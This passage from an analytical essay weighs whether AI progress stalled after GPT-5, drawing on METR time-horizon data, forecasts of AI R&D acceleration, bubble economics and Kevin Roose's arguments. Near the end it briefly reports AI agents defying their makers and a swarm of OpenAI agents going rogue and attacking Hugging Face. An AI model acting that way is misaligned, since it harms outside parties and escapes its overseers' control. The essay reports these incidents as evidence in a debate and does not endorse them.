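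The METR paper that introduced the measure (Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and others, 2025) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-5 was on or slightly above that trend. Obsolete conceded a relative slowdown because the horizon had grown 33-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and only 27-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. But the second period was five months shorter, and the horizon doubled about every 6.1 months during it, compared with 6.7 months during the first, so Obsolete did not need to concede a slowdown.

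These estimates are rough. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released three months after GPT-5, METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. Because the ranges are so wide, comparing two neighboring models shows very little, and only a run of models can establish a trend.

A more serious problem with automated scoring is that code can pass the tests without being ready to use. METR's *Research Update* (2025), published five days after GPT-5's release, describes a trial of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from that February, on 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. Its code passed the maintainers' tests 38 percent of the time. METR's researchers then read 15 of its submissions and found none good enough to merge as it stood. All four that had passed the maintainers' tests lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation.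 The researchers guessed that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that had passed, about a third of the time the whole task had taken the human maintainer.

The sample was small, the projects had unusually high standards, and the model had only basic tools. Still, the finding helps explain why AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20 percent slower in a METR trial in the first half of 2025, when the best models supposedly had horizons of around an hour. So the horizon overstates how much useful work a model can do. But the plateau claim is about how fast ability is improving, and METR noted that performance on the softer requirements could be improving just as fast from a lower starting point.

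A later trial might have settled this, but METR (2026) reported in February that many developers now refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The measured benefit was probably too small because the trial lost the people who valued the tools most.

### Greenblatt's doubling times

Greenblatt estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. If the doubling time is *d* days, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(365/*d*) in a year. Starting from GPT-5's 137 minutes, that gives:

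| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 135 days (2025) | 6.5-fold | 14.9 hours |
| 170 days (Greenblatt's forecast) | 4.4-fold | 10.1 hours |
| 185 days (2024) | 3.9-fold | 9.0 hours |
| 210 days (historical) | 3.3-fold | 7.6 hours |

He chose 170 days for the next two years because the fast pace of 2025 might have come from a single jump when OpenAI released o3. At that rate, models would reach a horizon of two working weeks, or 80 hours, around the start of 2028.

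Greenblatt thought AI progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than the historical average, which counted against the idea that it had leveled off soon after GPT-4. Yet GPT-5 made him expect powerful AI later, because he had thought very fast progress in 2025 was quite possible, perhaps enough to reach an eight-hour horizon by August, and it hadn't happened. He lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25 percent to about 15 percent. For the start of 2033, he lowered it only from 50 to 45 percent. Someone could therefore be disappointed by GPT-5, and sensibly change his forecasts because of it, without believing that progress had slowed.

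METR's later measurements were above his forecast. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, about three and a half months after GPT-5. By then the 210-day trend would have reached about 3 hours 15 minutes and the 135-day trend about 4 hours. METR estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 50 minutes, which its researcher David Rein discussed in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026).

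In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The timing suggests that the new model had reached that range. On the 135-day trend, the horizon would have been only about 9 hours by then. Getting from GPT-5's horizon to 16 hours in those nine months takes a doubling about every 98 days. METR had switched to a larger set of tasks, so the comparison isn't exact, but the error would have to be very large for these figures to be consistent with a slowdown.

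### The pace of progress in late 2026

By November 2026, METR was asking how much AI progress had sped up. After spending eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data, its staff estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny, reports that METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, growth was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

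Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence was open to more than one interpretation. Even so, every figure METR gave points to faster progress. The data scientist Ben Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. That is awkward for Newport's car metaphor, because developers seem to have improved their models much more than he thought possible without such growth.

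A doubling of overall progress would mean a much larger speedup in the researchers' own work. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, explained why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capability grows through better methods and more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply all of the acceleration, so they have to arrive perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Finding them takes labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power is fixed, labor has to increase by the square of the speedup. Allowing for uncertainty about the first step, Cotra put the necessary increase at four to nine times, then raised it to roughly ten because good ideas get harder to find. She called the estimate very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the assumption that labor and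 computing power matter equally.

Most of this evidence comes from tasks whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found acceleration on three measures of capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not extend to work that is harder to verify. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR tested such work by asking models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. The exponential trend continued on coding and similar tasks.

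Epoch AI then tried models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them as it would grade a person. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that led Epoch's own index of benchmark results. Marcus could fairly cite that finding as evidence that models can top the benchmarks and still fall short at real work, but it doesn't show that they have stopped improving.

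The doubts that remained in 2026 were mostly narrower than those of August 2025. Kapoor, whom the Financial Times had quoted on GPT-5, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and that a fuller understanding would take much more work. Some forecasters who accepted METR's fast trend expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies had at first spent little on reinforcement learning, so they could increase that spending much faster than their total budgets, but only until it made up a large share of them.

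Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objected to both sides. Saying that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall requires a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as degrees do for temperature, and he argued that no such scale exists. In METR's figures, the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 27 times the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 when measured in minutes, but slightly smaller when measured in doublings. Lewis's objection is a good reason to distrust precise statements about acceleration, including the estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled. It is a much weaker defense of the claim that progress had stopped, because that claim is false if new models can reliably do things the old ones could not.

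## How Roose's argument fared after GPT-5

By August 22, 2025, the argument about GPT-5 had turned to money. Roose and Newton opened their podcast that day by asking whether investors had put too much into AI. According to the notes for Hard Fork's *Is This an A.I. Bubble?* (2025), they discussed the cases for and against, and who stood to lose most. The notes don't include either host's verdict. The suggested reading included Newton's account of his dinner with Altman and an article headlined "Companies Are Pouring Billions Into A.I. It Has Yet to Pay Off."

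### Why a bubble is different from a plateau

Altman had done much to start the discussion. Transformer's *Bubbles can still change the world* reports that when reporters at the dinner asked whether AI was in a bubble, he answered "for sure." He thought investors as a whole were overexcited, but also that AI was "the most important thing to happen in a very long time." Sources' *No one knows how the AI bubble will pop* quotes a reporter who was at the dinner and recalled Altman comparing the moment to the dot-com boom, when "smart people get overexcited about a kernel of truth." The admission did him little harm. OpenAI's employees were reportedly planning to sell shares at a $500 billion valuation, and doubts about the market in general would hurt weaker start-ups more than OpenAI.

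The other prompt was an MIT study claiming that 95 percent of organizations investing in generative AI were getting "zero return." Sources considered the study more nuanced than the headlines about it. The figure counts organizations, not dollars, so a few large successes could outweigh many small failures. It also depends on what managers count as a return and how soon they look for one. If an employee finishes a report in half the time, for example, the company records no savings until it finds a use for the spare hours.

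A company might also get nothing from AI because the model isn't good enough, because it bought the wrong product, or because its staff never changed how they worked. Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, thought companies were simply bad at putting AI to use, and said that anyone who had spent serious time with the models could see this. His conclusion was too quick, because the experienced programmers in METR's trial earlier that year worked more slowly when they used AI tools on their own projects. But even if weak models explained every failure, someone would have to repeat the survey with newer models to find out whether models are improving.

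The case for a bubble was fairly strong. Hashim agreed that many AI start-ups had business models that made little sense, and he thought Perplexity did not deserve its $20 billion valuation. The leading developers weren't profitable, but their revenues were rising fast and they couldn't keep up with demand. Altman had said that OpenAI made money on inference (answering users' questions), and Hashim attributed the losses mostly to the cost of training new models. However, a company that must keep training new models to keep its customers can't treat that cost as optional.

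A simple formula separates the price of an AI company from the quality of its models. Suppose customers spend *R* on AI each year, the company gets a share *s* of that spending, it keeps a fraction *m* as profit, and investors pay *k* dollars for each dollar of yearly profit. The company is then worth

*V* = *k* × *m* × *s* × *R*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that *R* is $500 billion, *s* is 20 percent, *m* is 25 percent and *k* is 20. The company is then worth $500 billion. If competitors force it to cut prices until its profit margin falls to 10 percent, it is worth $200 billion. Its shareholders have lost 60 percent of their money, even though its models are as good as before and its customers are better off.

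A plateau in capability would also hurt the company, because customers would have less reason to spend more and investors would pay less for its future growth. That could well burst a bubble, but a crash alone would not show that capability had plateaued. A crash could still slow later progress by cutting off the money for chips and data centers, which would matter to Roose's argument because he had already allowed that a shortage of chips or energy might delay powerful AI.

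Hashim distinguished bubbles in things that turn out to be useless, such as tulips, from bubbles in technologies that change the world anyway, such as canals, railroads and the internet. He put AI in the second group, but said his assessment would change if progress slowed. Newton reached a similar view in 2026 in Platformer's *We may now know what kind of AI bubble this is*, subtitled "Think railroads, not crypto." The comparison suits the technology, but it is worrying for shareholders because many railroad investors lost heavily. It fits the equipment less well, because AI chips become obsolete much sooner than railroad track.

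The leading AI companies could still raise money more than a year after GPT-5's launch. By November 2026 Anthropic had sold shares to the public and become one of the largest companies in the world, according to the notes for The New Yorker Radio Hour's *Kevin Roose on a Year of A.I. Boom and Backlash*. That doesn't rule out a bubble, since prices are also high during one.

### Roose's statements after the launch

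Roose went on treating AI as a technology that was changing work quickly. In an undated Hard Fork episode transcribed by the podcast transcript site StationLM, he said he could imagine companies using AI to build their own internal software, with "one or two full time developers" to oversee and repair it. He did not expect chief executives to do the programming. Newton went further and predicted that writing code by hand would become "an obsolete behavior." Roose's version is more useful because it can be checked against how many people companies employ and how much software they buy.

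The hosts discussed layoffs in another episode, recorded after the Times had sued Perplexity. According to StationLM's summary, Newton analyzed "AI washing," the practice of blaming AI for job cuts that companies wanted to make for other reasons. One example of an overstaffed company was DocuSign, which had 7,000 employees for a document-signing business. If overstaffing explains many of the cuts, they are poor evidence that AI can do the work of the people who were laid off.

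Roose spoke publicly more often in the fall of 2026, around the October 6 publication of *The AGI Chronicles*, his history of the race to build AGI. On October 1, CBS News ran an interview, *Kevin Roose on AI* (2026), under his remark that "we are faced with very intelligent, charming sociopaths." CBS presented the remark in the context of a series of reports about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, defying the people who made them. Roose's remark assumes that the systems are capable and expresses worry about how they behave, which is a different concern from how fast they are improving.

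By then Roose had left the Times, and NPR (2026) had announced in September that he and Newton would host a new AI podcast, Machine Gods. On October 22, in *Introducing Machine Gods*, Newton and Roose (2026) set out an approach they called "AI realism." They wrote that they did not agree on everything but were closely aligned on this, so it is fair to treat the statement as Roose's view too.

The statement describes a debate between two extremes. Skeptics such as Marcus and the linguist Emily Bender argue that flaws in language models will keep them from anything like superintelligence, while accelerationists want the government to spread the technology as fast as possible. Roose and Newton placed themselves with the many people in between who were trying to understand what the week's AI news meant for them. Newsroom America's *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast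 With NPR* (2026) quotes them as writing, "We believe, first and foremost, that nothing is inevitable." They expected neither a preordained dystopia nor the "post-AGI utopia" that some boosters had promised.

This is a little more guarded than Roose's column "Powerful A.I. Is Coming," but it doesn't contradict it. In 2025 he had called AGI probable, not inevitable, and most of what he rejected in 2026 was certainty about its consequences. He and Newton also said they would take seriously AI company employees' warnings about catastrophic risks. They cited a swarm of OpenAI agents that had gone rogue and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and later industry warnings about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Roose had relied on insiders' predictions in March 2025, but by October 2026 he could also cite an actual incident.

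Roose does not mention GPT-5 in any of these remarks or say whether the launch changed his expectations. He had not disowned his earlier position, and in November 2026 his website still featured a piece on why he thought people should take the possibility of transformative AI seriously.

### The March 2025 arguments after GPT-5

This section uses the premises of Roose's three arguments to assess how GPT-5 affected each one. Roose may not share these assessments.

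The launch slightly weakened Roose's argument from the alarm of insiders. Altman had advertised a significant leap, and many users did not notice one, so his later promises deserved less trust. Some people close to the industry were also becoming more cautious in public. In the week of the bubble episode, Eric Schmidt and Selina Xu wrote that nobody could be certain how soon AGI would arrive, and that Silicon Valley's fixation on it was alienating the public and distracting from uses of existing technology. Transformer quoted them alongside Matteo Wong of The Atlantic, who found that the industry's apocalyptic voices were becoming "more panicked—and harder to dismiss." The alarm had not faded, and there was no particular reason why it should have, since researchers at Anthropic or Google DeepMind could learn very little about their own models from a poorly managed launch at OpenAI.

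The better test is how GPT-5 changed the views of informed people who had nothing to sell. Greenblatt fits that description better than Altman does. GPT-5 made him expect powerful AI later, but he changed his estimates only modestly, and mostly for the next few years. Roose's argument needed a correction of roughly the same size.

GPT-5 weakened the argument from improving models more, at least as a way of persuading people. Roose had pointed to increasingly rare mistakes and rising scores on the AIME. By August 2025, neither everyday use nor the AIME, on which o1 had already scored 74 percent, left much room for visible improvement. Readers who judged progress by Roose's kinds of evidence could reasonably have concluded then that it was slowing, even though harder tests showed that it wasn't.

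The router also exposed a gap between a company's best model and the one most people use, and his column had not considered that gap. It is a reason to expect the consequences of powerful AI to arrive later than the capabilities, though it doesn't refute his claim that powerful AI was near.

GPT-5 barely weakened Roose's argument for preparing early. The measure in the earlier example costs 10, returns 4 in any case and prevents a loss of 60 if powerful AI arrives. Greenblatt's probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 fell from 25 percent to 15 percent. With those probabilities, the measure's expected benefit falls from 19 to 13, which is still more than it costs. If it would prevent a loss of only 30, the benefit falls from 11.5 to 8.5, and the measure is no longer worth taking. The disappointment of GPT-5 was therefore a reason to drop some expensive measures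 whose value had been marginal, but not the cheap ones that made up most of Roose's list.

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation published in November 2026, supports him on this point. In it, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected superintelligence in 2027, and Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation was 2040, agreed that civilization needed a workable plan. Erdil's date is later than 2036, the year Roose had used to show that preparation was worthwhile even if AGI came late. But the two men's agreement rests partly on the near term. Erdil put the chance of an "intelligence explosion" producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20 percent, which is high enough by itself to justify a good deal of preparation.

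Roose's further claim, that people were unprepared for the AI they already had, looked stronger after GPT-5 than before it. Two problems that arose with the models available by 2025 supported it. OpenAI had more data on ChatGPT's users than anyone and still failed to foresee how they would react to losing GPT-4o. Jeff Horwitz, the Reuters reporter who was the guest on Hard Fork's bubble episode, had uncovered an internal Meta policy that permitted the company's chatbots to engage in romantic role-playing with children.

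### The charge that Roose trusts the industry too much

Criticism of Roose continued in 2026, much of it personal. According to the summary in StationLM's *Better Offline*, an episode of a podcast critical of the technology industry portrayed him as an "AI shill" who had once promoted cryptocurrency and who represented uncritical coverage in the mainstream press. Defector had already made much the same attack.

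A more serious version of the criticism doesn't depend on his motives. For *The AGI Chronicles*, Roose drew on more than 150 interviews with insiders at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People who think AGI is a poor bet rarely work at those companies, so his sources have the same bias as the ones he relied on in San Francisco in 2025, and interviewing more insiders doesn't correct it. A reporter who needs their cooperation for the next story also has some reason to be gentle with them.

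Roose and Newton answered the general charge, but not this version of it. They promised to challenge the hype and to examine what AI companies were doing, not just what they said, according to a summary of the email announcing their show in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). They also named their financial backers, Emerson Collective, the Hewlett Foundation and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, and said that these would have no influence on editorial decisions. This disclosure doesn't address the critics' main complaint, which was about sources.

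Their choice of guests is better evidence. For the second episode of Machine Gods, they interviewed two safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired and who could presumably criticize the company more freely than its current staff. On the Hard Fork episode about layoffs, the journalist Jasmine Sun explained why AI models struggle with creative writing. Uncritical promoters would be unlikely to invite such guests. However, former safety researchers are still insiders, and most of them left believing that the technology was powerful and dangerous. To correct for the bias in his sources, Roose would need to spend as much time with outsiders, such as economists who measure AI's effect on output or managers who tried it and gave up.

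The "AI realism" statement also has a weakness. Newsroom America reports that Roose and Newton saw self-interest in both the skeptics and the accelerationists. They may be right, but whether Marcus's arguments about generalization are correct doesn't depend on what he gains from making them, and the same is true of Roose's. A position also isn't more likely to be true because it falls between two extremes. In August 2025 the moderate view was that AI progress was slowing somewhat, but METR's later measurements were closer to what the more excited insiders had expected.

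### Whether the AGI forecast came true

Roose had predicted that one or more companies would claim to have created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. At the start of December 2026, more than a year of that period remained. Roose did not say that the company had to be a leading one, so a start-up seeking attention could fulfill the forecast by claiming AGI in a press release.

The views of people who followed the technology closely are more informative about whether AGI had arrived. In late November 2026, Kokotajlo and Erdil were still debating when AI would surpass every human expert. That is a higher standard than Roose's definition of AGI, but Erdil also put full automation well in the future, and the work that still needed people presumably included many cognitive tasks.

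Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who hosted them, addressed something closer to Roose's standard. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he called it "totally wrong" to look at a system like GPT-6 and conclude that it could automate all white-collar work. He said the models lacked basic learning capabilities, which held back their productivity. Fifteen months earlier, Altman had given much the same reason for not calling GPT-5 AGI. Patel still expected superintelligence by 2030.
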